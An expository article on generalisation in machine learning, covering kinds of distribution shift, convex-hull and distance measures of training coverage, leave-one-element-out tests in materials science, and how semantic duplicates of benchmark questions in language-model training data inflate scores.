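# Generalisation and training coverage in AI systems: what counts as out-of-distribution competence

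## Training data, test data and kinds of distribution shift

In machine learning, generalisation is success on cases that were not in a system's training data. A spam filter generalises when it correctly sorts new mail, and a language model generalises when it solves a problem whose solution was not in its training data. But a system may also answer an unfamiliar-looking question correctly because its training data contained something very similar. Coverage is the extent to which training data contain cases close to those tested, under a stated measure of closeness. Researchers can check coverage fairly easily when they have collected a few thousand training examples themselves, but usually not when a model was trained on much of the web.

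A system that handles an unusual case because it has learned the rule behind the task should also handle other unusual cases, whereas one that relied on similar examples in its training data will fail where there are no such examples.

### Fitting a model and testing it

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input $x$, such as a picture or a passage of text, and returns a prediction $f(x)$. Training requires examples that pair an input with its right answer, or label, $y$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how far a prediction is from the label. Statisticians treat the examples as draws from a training distribution $P$: the process, with its probabilities, that produced them. Developers want a low risk, which is the expected loss over that process:

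$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Nobody knows $P$ exactly, so training minimises the average loss over the $n$ examples at hand, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

A model with enough parameters can reduce this average to zero by memorising the examples, so a low value is poor evidence of anything else. The usual remedy is to set aside a random part of the data before training and score the model only on that part. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Because the same process produced both parts, the test score is a fair estimate of $R_P$, but it does not estimate performance on data from any other process. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*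 (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares the score to a contract about the model's average performance on future data from the training distribution.

Language models are a more complicated case because developers train them in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, so the labels come from the text itself. This produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent, often starting with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers.

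Reinforcement learning commonly comes after that. The model makes attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes attempts like the higher-rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer, or from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Researchers call the rule such a system uses to choose its actions a policy.

A model trained in several stages has several training distributions. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy of work on language systems, therefore distinguishes the pretraining, fine-tuning and test distributions. A question can be new relative to the fine-tuning data but common in the pretraining text.

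### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a system trained on and the one it meets in use. The probability of an input together with its label splits into two factors, and the standard classification of shifts starts from them:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) gives the example of an image classifier that failed on cows at the beach. A cow on sand is still labelled a cow, so the relation between picture and label is the same, but beach pictures are more common. The classifier failed because it had relied on the grass behind cows in the training pictures. Grass was a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in training but is not what the task is about.

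Label shift is a change in $p(y)$ that leaves $p(x \mid y)$ the same. Suppose that 90% of people with influenza cough, as do 10% of people without it. In summer, when 1% of patients have influenza, a coughing patient has about an 8% chance of having it. In winter, when 20% of patients have it, the chance is about 69%. The illness produces the same symptoms in both seasons, but the best prediction from a cough differs. Label shift therefore also changes $p(y \mid x)$, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes in its comparison of shift types.

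In concept shift, the relation between input and answer, $p(y \mid x)$, changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces distribution shift with the question of which team the footballer Lionel Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may answer Paris Saint-Germain when the correct answer is now Inter Miami. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* notes that no learning method can withstand arbitrary changes of this kind, because they are not reflected in the data it learned from.

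The type of shift depends on what we count as the input. If $x$ is the whole photograph, the cow on the beach is a case of covariate shift. If a model has in effect reduced each photograph to its background, it faces a concept shift, because the probability of "cow" given a grassy background differs between pastures and other grassy places.

### Rare cases and cases outside the support

"Out-of-distribution" is used loosely for both cases the training process rarely produces and cases it cannot produce. The support of the distribution separates the two. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) formally defines the support as the set of points for which every neighbourhood, however small, has a probability above zero.

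If a kind of case turns up once in a million draws, a training set of a million examples contains one on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. A set of a billion contains about a thousand. A kind of case outside the support of the training distribution appears in neither set. Corpus size therefore matters for language models. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) observes that their training corpora have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020. A problem rare enough to be missing from an older corpus may resemble many examples in a new one.

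Calling a shift "covariate" requires comparing $p(y \mid x)$ in training with $p(y \mid x)$ in use, but the training $p(y \mid x)$ has no determinate value outside the support of the training distribution. Chen and Xia prove that its average over a test distribution that extends beyond the support is arbitrary, so error bounds that include it are loose and impossible to estimate. They instead match test cases with training cases, mostly nearby ones, and compare the labels within each pair. Their error bound requires a limit on how fast the model's predictions can change as the input changes. This requirement is sensible, but the limit has to come from the choice of model because no amount of data from inside the support can supply it.

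### One curve to 30 degrees, two beyond

Suppose a grower records how many millimetres a plant grows per day at different temperatures. She has 980 readings spread evenly between 0 and 25 degrees, and only 20 between 25 and 30. Each reading has a random error of about 2 mm. She wants predictions for 20, 29 and 40 degrees.

About 39 readings lie within half a degree of 20 degrees. Their average has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{39}$, or 0.3 mm, so the prediction there is good whatever kind of curve she fits. Temperatures near 29 degrees are rare in her data, with four readings and a standard error of 1 mm. A hundred times as many readings from the same process would reduce that error to 0.1 mm. She has no readings at 40 degrees, and would still have none after the hundredfold increase.

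Curve A is a straight line, with 0.5 mm of growth for each degree. Curve B is the same line up to 30 degrees, after which heat damage takes away 1.5 mm for each further degree.

| Temperature | Readings within half a degree | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 39 | 10 mm | 10 mm |
| 29 | 4 | 14.5 mm | 14.5 mm |
| 40 | 0 | 20 mm | 0 mm |

The curves make identical predictions on every training example and on every example that a random held-out test could contain, so no score computed from the grower's data can favour one of them. Inductive bias determines the prediction at 40 degrees. This is the set of assumptions built into a learning system that settle its predictions where the data do not. A program that fits only straight lines returns curve A, while a botanist who knows about heat damage would choose something like curve B. If either curve turns out to be right at 40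 degrees, it will be because of the assumption used to choose it.

D'Amour and colleagues give a less artificial example, forecasting an epidemic from its first weeks. In their model, the disease spreads at a rate $\beta$ and people stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Infections at first grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. A rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days and a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days both give growth of 0.2 per day, but the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with under 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ at which the fitting program happened to start, so an arbitrary starting value acted as an inductive bias.

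They found the same looseness in real data. They used the UK Biobank, a large database of British health and genetic records, to build 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable genetic markers they used. All did about equally well on British test data. Their accuracy varied far more on people outside that group, and the rank correlation between accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the best performer on the ordinary test would have been almost no help in finding one that transferred. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that empirical risk minimisation, by definition, leaves out-of-distribution performance undetermined, because it estimates risk on in-distribution data alone.

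### What theory can promise

Some promises survive a change of distribution. The best known comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, whose running example is a spam filter trained on one group's mail (the source) and handed to a new user (the target). For any predictor $h$ from a class $H$ of yes-or-no classifiers,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S, T) + \lambda$$

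Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the error rates on source and target. The middle term, half the divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$, is the largest gap, over all pairs of predictors in the class, between how often the pair disagrees on source inputs and how often it disagrees on target inputs. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint predictor $h^*$, the member of the class that minimises that sum.

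The proof starts from the fact that $h$ can err on the target only where $h^*$ errs or the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence, and on the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound. For example, if the filter misclassifies 5% of the old mail, the largest gap is 8 percentage points and $\lambda$ is 3%, its error rate on the new user's mail is at most 16%.

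The result is attractive because the divergence needs no labels. One can estimate it by training a classifier to tell the two users' unlabelled messages apart, with a correction for sample size. But $\lambda$ depends on the target's labels, which are missing. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some predictor does well on both domains. If the new user has a different idea of what spam is, there may be no such predictor, and a low source error is then little evidence of a low error on the new user's mail.

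The bound is also only an upper limit, and the true error may be far below it. The grower's problem can be restated as a yes-or-no question, whether the plant will gain more than 10 mm. The two curves always give the same answer between 0 and 30 degrees and opposite answers at 40. If the class includes both, the gap between the two disagreement rates is 100 percentage points, so the bound permits any error rate at 40 degrees and is useless there. The bound has to allow for the worst pair in the class, so it is no lower for a training method that happens to prefer the right curve.

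### Two explanations of a good score

A new model may beat its predecessor on a test that looks unlike its training data because it learned a better rule, or because it was trained on more material close to the test. A larger training set can cause either, and the score would be the same in both cases.

The grower could add readings from a heated greenhouse at 38 to 42 degrees. Forty degrees would then be inside the support, and a flexible curve would pass through the right value there, but the prediction for 55 degrees would be as doubtful as before. The epidemic forecaster could wait a few weeks, until growth starts to slow because fewer people remain to infect. Far fewer combinations of $\beta$ and $D$ fit the data once they include the slowdown, so the forecast of the peak improves even though no observation comes from the peak. The added data extend coverage in the grower's case and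 lead to a better rule in the forecaster's. A bigger scrape of the web may well do both, but nobody has measured how much it does of each.

The kind of training data matters as well as the amount. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the data used to train language models while keeping the training settings fixed. Data resembling a benchmark raised scores on narrow measures but limited the models' broader development, while data that widened coverage led to better generalisation. That improvement may reflect competence beyond the training data, or the wider data may simply have been closer to the tests used to measure generalisation.

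Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, 2025) tested the explanations against each other without seeing anyone's training data. They compared 56 base models on two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 led older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task-related material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and 600,000 mathematics examples. The lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the newer models were better learners, some of the lead should have remained.

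Memory of particular questions does not fully explain the newer models' advantage. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no significant lead under the usual scoring, which is based on the probability a model assigns to each answer. They gained one when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Practice at a format is a real skill, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard it as cheating, but it differs from the knowledge and reasoning that the benchmarks are meant to measure. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt compares the problem to choosing between a weaker student who crammed for the exam and a better one who did not.

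Adding a second unfamiliar test may not settle whether a model has learned a better rule, because improvement on one test does not always come with improvement on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) scored models from two families, OLMo2 and OPT, on several out-of-distribution tests during fine-tuning. After controlling for in-distribution performance, they found no general pattern in whether scores on two tests rose together or moved in opposite directions, which depended strongly on the model. Anyone claiming out-of-distribution success therefore has to specify how the test cases were new and check the training data to support the claim. This check is seldom possible for language models, because most developers keep the data private. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, nobody has yet evaluated a language model under a strict and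 verified separation of training and test material.

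## Interpolation, extrapolation and coverage: when a case lies outside the data

The grower's 40 degrees is clearly outside her data, because her model has one input and her readings stop at 30. A storm stronger than any in the weather record is also clearly outside the data. But a model that takes small colour photographs has thousands of inputs, one for each colour value of each pixel, and it is much less clear what it would mean for a new photograph to lie outside its training photographs.

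### The convex hull

The usual geometric answer treats each training example as a point whose coordinates are its features, and draws the convex hull around the points. In two dimensions this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In general, a case $x$ lies in the hull of the training examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$ if it is a weighted average of them:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i = 1$$

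On this definition, a model interpolates when it makes a prediction for a case inside the hull and extrapolates when the case is outside. Constructing the whole hull is impractical in many dimensions, but checking a single point is easy. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) explain in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can search for suitable weights, and that the point is outside the hull if there are none.

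The hull can be a useful guide when there are few features. *Identification of high-reliability regions of machine learning predictions in materials science* (2023) applied it to oxides and perovskites in a space of five features. On four datasets, errors inside the hull were low. The large errors occurred outside it, although most predictions there were also good.

### Why new examples almost always fall outside

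Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that in more than about 100 dimensions a new example almost never lies in the convex hull of the training data. A point is outside the hull if some weighted sum of its features is larger than the same sum for every training example. With 1,000 training examples and 100 independent features, a new example has a 99.8% chance of staying within the training range on any one feature, but only an 82% chance of doing so on all 100. To be in the hull, it must also stay in range on every weighted sum, such as the first feature minus twice the second. There are infinitely many of these sums, and in 100 dimensions the new example is almost certainly out of range on at least one.

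Balestriero and colleagues rely on a theorem that the mathematicians Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved in 1988. In their statement of it, $N$ training points and one new point fall uniformly at random in a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the probability that the new point lies in the hull tends to 0 if

$$N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and to 1 if $N$ is larger. For $d = 100$ the threshold is $2^{50}/100$, or about 11 trillion points. Twenty more dimensions multiply it by about 850. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has about a million training images with 150,528 values each.

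Eleven trillion is too low, and correcting it strengthens the argument. The original theorem concerns whether all $N$ points are corners of their own hull, which is almost certain when $N$ is below roughly eleven trillion. Above that threshold, some point probably lies inside the hull of the others, but a typical new point may still lie outside, so the number needed to enclose it is far larger.

Balestriero and colleagues also checked three image collections, because real images do not fill a ball uniformly. The share of test images inside the hull fell roughly exponentially as they included more pixels. They found the same pattern in a trained network's internal representation, the 512 numbers it computes from each image before classifying it. With 10 of those numbers, at least 90% of test images were in the hull, but with 30 the share was 14% for handwritten digits and at most 1% for the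 two photograph collections.

Even if natural images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, a new image can still fall outside the convex hull of the training images. A single number, the angle, locates a point on a circle, yet each point lies outside the hull of any set of other points on the circle. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, which can be high even for a curve, because a curve can wind through many dimensions.

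Balestriero and colleagues conclude that working models extrapolate constantly, and that extrapolation in this sense does not indicate how well a model generalises. The second conclusion is more useful. Their test images were ordinary held-out images from the same collections as the training images, and a criterion that counts nearly all of them as extrapolation cannot identify unusual cases.

### Distance to the training data

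Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the facts about high dimensions but disputes the choice of space. He trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, then examined the 128 artificial neurons in the last hidden layer, just before the output. He compressed their activity into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers with an autoencoder, a second network trained to pass its input through a narrow bottleneck and then reconstruct it. When he fed the reconstructed activity back into the classifier, four to eight numbers were enough to preserve its accuracy.

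Almost all test images lay inside the hull in that compressed space, although they did not in the raw space of 128 neurons. The more accurate networks also needed fewer numbers. Bonnasse-Gahot takes this to mean that good networks succeed because they represent images so that new ones become interpolations. But whether the images count as interpolations also depends on the size chosen for the bottleneck, since only about half of them lay inside the hull when it had 16 numbers.

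In the 16-number case, he could compare the hull with a simpler measure, the distance from a test image to the nearest training image. Distance was a much better predictor of whether the network would classify the image correctly. The network made more errors on images far from any training example, even inside the hull, and it usually classified images correctly if they were just outside the hull but close to an example. Barbiero and colleagues had anticipated this possibility but maintained that points outside the hull are harder in most practical cases.

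Physicists found much the same with a different kind of model. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, studied models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. With 10 to 20 features, almost every test case was outside the hull, even for a flat cluster of 13 gold atoms that never rearranged itself. Hull membership therefore gave no information about accuracy. The researchers then estimated how densely the training data filled the region around each test case:

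$$\rho(x) = \frac{k - 1}{M V}$$

Here $M$ is the number of training points and $V$ is the volume that the $k$ nearest ones occupy. Errors in the predicted forces rose as this density fell, but the density depended on the choice of features, and its relation to error varied between materials and models.

### Choosing the features and the distance

A change of units can alter which training example is nearest. Suppose the grower also records water, and wants a prediction for 29 degrees and 40 mm a week. One past reading was at 24 degrees and 40 mm, and another was at 29 degrees and 30 mm. The first is nearer if she measures water in millimetres, because the distances are 5 and 10, but the second is nearer if she uses centimetres, because its distance falls to 1 while the first stays at 5.

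Statisticians often avoid the problem of units by measuring distance relative to the spread of the data, using what is called the Mahalanobis distance. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, illustrate it with a point that is equally far, in ordinary distance, from the centres of two training sets, one tightly clustered and one spread out. Its Mahalanobis distance from the clustered set is more than three times its distance from the spread-out one. But rescaling does not show which differences affect the answer. Grasselli and colleagues also discuss "activity cliffs", pairs of molecules with nearly the same structure and very different properties. If a test molecule forms such a pair with a molecule in the training data, the model may predict its properties badly even though the two are close neighbours.

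In principle, training data needs to cover only the features that affect the answer. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a version of this for yes-or-no questions whose true answer depends on a few of many features. It shows that a rule that uses few features and fits enough training examples will do well on any new distribution that overlaps sufficiently with the training distribution on the features that the rule or the true answer depends on. The other features may change arbitrarily. However, checking the overlap requires knowing which features the true answer depends on, and for a hard task that is usually part of what the model has to discover.

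Another formal result, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), makes the dependence on distance explicit. If every test task lies within a distance $r$ of some training task, the error on any test task is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{train}} + 2Lr$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ bounds the error on the training tasks and $L$ limits how fast things can change with distance. The distance in the theorem is not directly computable, so the experiments substitute a hand-made description of each task. The measured coverage is then only as good as that description.

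Measuring distance in the trained model's last hidden layer, using the features it has learned, can make the reasoning about coverage circular. The model's predictions depend directly on that layer, so the distance should be relevant to them. However, two inputs that are close together in that layer get similar predictions even if their correct labels differ. A network that recognises cows by the grass will place a horse in a meadow close to its training cows, so the horse will count as well covered, and the network will confidently classify it as a cow.

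Measuring coverage by distance in a model's own representation can also mislead researchers about why the model succeeds. Training shapes that representation, so a model that has learned a general rule may place a truly novel case near familiar ones because the rule applies to both. Researchers who then attribute the success to coverage mistake generalisation for a property of the data. They can reduce this risk by choosing the features before training, or by using a representation from outside the model under test. They should also check that the distance predicts errors.

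### Leaving out elements and crystal symmetries

Materials science suits these questions because researchers can remove every compound containing a given element from a database and know that none remains, which is much harder to do with images collected from the web. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 700 such tests in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. Most concerned formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its pure elements. The researchers took these values from three databases of physics calculations with about 76,000, 146,000 and one million entries.

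In each test they removed one kind of material from the training data and used it as the test set. They left out all materials that contained a given element, or any element from one row (period) or column (group) of the periodic table, or all crystals with a given symmetry. The models included ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of linked atoms, and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones (boosted trees). Li and colleagues scored them with

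$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average true value in the test set. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0.

The models did surprisingly well. On the Materials Project database of 146,000 entries, the graph network scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out one element, and the boosted trees did so in 68%. The graph network did even better in the tests that left out one space group, the finest of the symmetry classes, scoring above 0.95 in all of them. This is probably because a slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one of another class, so close relatives of the removed crystals remain in the training data.

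Success on a missing element depends on how the model represents elements. The graph network and the trees receive attributes such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, which relate a missing element to its neighbours. A language model in the study, LLM-Prop, read each element's symbol as a separate piece of text. It did well on random test data but performed worst in most of the missing-element tests. *Advancing Universal Deep Learning for Electronic-Structure Hamiltonian Prediction of Materials* (2025) similarly credits a physics-based description of atoms for an accurate prediction on a structure containing neon, which was absent from training, but it tested only one such structure.

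Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the main failures. For hydrogen and fluorine, $R^2$ was sometimes negative, which is worse than predicting the average. All the models overestimated the formation energies of compounds of these two elements. The graph network's errors were systematic, so its predictions still correlated with the true values, at 0.7 for hydrogen and 0.9 for oxygen, and might help rank materials. A shortage of training data did not explain the failures. Electronegativity did not explain them either, because the graph network performed well on chlorine and bromine, which are also electronegative. Li and colleagues traced the errors mostly to chemical composition and less to crystal structure.

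### Which left-out materials were covered

Li and colleagues compared the materials in representation space to find out why most tests were easy. They used a program called UMAP to project each representation onto a plane, then estimated the density of training data around each test material. They counted a material as covered if this density was above a fixed threshold.

| Left out of training | Representation | Share of test materials covered |
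|---|---|---|
| Magnesium compounds | Graph network | 76% |
| Oxygen compounds | Graph network | 13% |
| Hydrogen compounds | Graph network | 13% |
| Materials with five or more elements | Graph network | 92% |
| Compounds of period 5 elements | Descriptors designed by people | 93% |

Coverage was related to accuracy within a test as well as between tests. For the oxygen compounds, $R^2$ was above 0.9 in the covered region and close to 0 outside it. Earlier researchers had presented success on the test with five or more elements as an emergent ability of large models. The training set stops at four elements, but a material with five may still closely resemble many training examples if the model represents it by its atoms and their surroundings.

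This analysis has two weaknesses. First, projecting points onto a plane can make them look closer to the data than they are. Balestriero and colleagues showed this for eight other projection methods, using the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the convex hull of the others. Second, the circularity described above applies here, because four of the five representations in the table came from the graph network under test. The period 5 result is stronger evidence because people designed its descriptors in advance.

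Later work gives reason for caution about learned representations. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 methods for detecting unfamiliar materials from the representations of trained graph networks. The study scored each method by the probability that it rates a random material from a left-out group as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across 264 combinations of property, network and left-out group, the best method averaged only 0.531.

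Such a low score could mean that the groups were not new in any way that mattered, and in 111 of the combinations the network was no less accurate on the left-out group. It could also mean that the representation had lost the relevant difference or that the methods had missed it. In some cases where the detection methods had failed, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups separated them almost perfectly. Density and distance were more informative when the network's errors rose sharply on the left-out group, which fits Li and colleagues' findings. Even so, using the scores to discard doubtful predictions achieved at most 37% of the benefit of knowing in advance which predictions were worst.

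The limitation extends beyond materials to image models. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) examined DINOv2, a large image model pretrained on internet-scale data. In a hard test of telling new pictures from familiar ones, the model's features for some of the two kinds overlapped so much that an error of over 5% was unavoidable. A model's own features can therefore make a case look covered only because they do not distinguish it from familiar cases.

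### More data and more kinds of data

Li and colleagues also varied the amount of training. When the training data covered most of the test materials, more data and longer training reduced the error, as they do on ordinary held-out data. When most of the test materials fell outside that coverage, more data and longer training reduced the error only slightly or increased it. With fluorine left out, the boosted trees' error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose steadily, while their error on other materials continued to fall. With hydrogen left out of the largest database, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials made the graph network's error on hydrogen compounds five times as large.

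None of the added materials contained hydrogen. They improved the model where it already had data, as a hundredfold increase in the grower's readings below 30 degrees would. The network's errors on hydrogen compounds also shifted towards overestimation, which suggests that it was learning a pattern that hydrogen does not follow, though Li and colleagues leave the root cause open.

Part of the harm may come from how researchers choose between versions of a model. Li and colleagues tuned their settings on in-distribution data. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) tested models on eight large tables of data and found that the method of choosing a version matters more as training sets grow. On several tables, when versions were chosen by their in-distribution scores, extra data made neural networks better in distribution and worse outside it. Boosted trees mostly gained less or got slightly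 worse. The harm that Li and colleagues measured may therefore be smaller under a different selection rule, though the hydrogen data would still be missing.

Adding different kinds of material might work better than adding more of the same. Datta (2026), in *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction*, extracted measurements from published papers to build a database of electro-optic materials, whose refractive index changes in an electric field. At four stages, Datta left out one material at a time and checked whether a model trained on the rest could beat a baseline that predicts the average.

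| Materials in the database | Records | Left-out materials on which the model beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 367 | 1 of 4 |
| 15 | 517 | 6 of 8 |
| 19 | 400 | 8 of 10 |
| 22 | 448 | 9 of 13 |

Datta concludes that success followed the number of distinct materials more than the number of records. The evidence is thin, because the success rate fell from 80% to 69% at the last stage and several of the left-out materials had only three to five records. The papers, the list of recognised materials and the software that filtered the measurements also changed between stages. Datta acknowledges that better filtering or different papers could have contributed to the rise, so it is consistent with an effect of coverage but does not prove it.

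He proposes a controlled test that trains on different subsets of materials from one fixed database. It would be worth recording how far each left-out material is from its nearest training material in every run, using features chosen beforehand. If accuracy improved only for materials that now had a closer training material, coverage would be the likely explanation. If it also improved for materials whose nearest training material was as distant as before, the extra variety would more likely have taught the model a better rule.

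## Duplicates and paraphrases of test questions in language-model training data

Removing a test question from a language model's training data is harder than removing an element from a materials database, because the same problem may also appear in different words, in another programming language or as part of a more general problem.

Researchers can learn something about why a model's benchmark score rose from how far the gain spreads to other questions. Memorising a question helps a model only with that question, while learning the solution to an equivalent one also helps with its rewordings. Practice with the benchmark's type of question, such as murder mysteries generated from a template, raises scores on new questions from the same benchmark. Only a broader ability, such as reasoning from scattered evidence, should raise scores on a different benchmark that needs the same reasoning.

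### An equivalent problem in other words

Contamination is the presence of test items, or their equivalents, in training data. An exact duplicate contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate has the same underlying problem as the test item but different wording. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

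One of their examples comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The test item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. An item in the training data asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 turns the first problem into a case of the second. For example, the string 1001000 becomes −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1. The run with the largest sum leaves out only the first number and adds up to 4, which matches the stretch 001000, with its five 0s and one 1.

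This definition is broad. Much of the difficulty of the string problem lies in noticing that it is really about sums, and a teacher would praise a student who noticed this for applying a known method to a new problem. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted the duplicates they found by type. In 63% of those for CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems, and 43% of those for MBPP, the two items were different problems that needed the same algorithm. Plain paraphrases in the same language made up only 10% and 19%. A count of semantic duplicates therefore partly measures how many useful methods a model can learn from the training data.

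### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues could look for duplicates because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its Olmo 3 language models. They searched all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, together about 260 gigabytes of text. They used an embedding model to convert each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. For each test item and each of five training datasets, they took 100 texts from the 0.1% most similar to the item. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, classified each text as a semantic duplicate or not, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked those flagged as duplicates.

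Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, because they searched so little of the pretraining data and because the judge missed some duplicates in a hand-labelled sample. But false matches could inflate the figures, since a single match is enough to count a problem as duplicated. With 500 candidates per problem, a judge that wrongly accepted one candidate in 500 would give about 63% of problems a false duplicate, and a check on 190 hand-labelled pairs is too small to rule out an error rate that low. This does not undermine the MBPP figure, because about 40% of the candidates were duplicates. For CodeForces, a more cautious figure is the 28% of problems whose closest match was a duplicate.

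Developers usually try to remove test items before training, a step called decontamination. Nearly all the methods they disclose compare strings of text. A common one looks for any run of 13 words that a training document shares with a test item, but this would not catch the binary-string example. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the published procedures for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, and several standard alternatives, on the duplicates they had found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. All the methods together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

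Some exact duplicates had also escaped removal. Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, probably because of the duplicates. However, it had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous training stage, where the researchers found no duplicates.

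### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how duplicates affect scores on MBPP, ZebraLogic and the murder mysteries from MuSR, which a language model wrote from logical outlines of the evidence. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen items), then tested it on the original items of both halves. For the semantic duplicates, other language models wrote new stories from the same MuSR outlines, reworded the ZebraLogic puzzles and wrote alternative solutions to the MBPP exercises. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied worked reasoning for Olmo 3 to learn from.

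Each benchmark also had a control, a different benchmark from roughly the same field. Shallow generalisation is a gain that extends to unseen items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent and shows a range where the researchers tried several kinds of semantic duplicate.

| Benchmark (control) | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
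|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
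| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. The training items were of the same type as those in the unseen half but duplicated none of them, so memory of particular mysteries cannot explain the gain there. The model had apparently learned how to solve this kind of mystery. Training on fresh mysteries that duplicated no test item might therefore have worked just as well, but the researchers did not report such a test. They did fine-tune on the texts in Olmo's training data that were most similar to MuSR items, which barely changed the score, but none of those texts was a MuSR-like problem.

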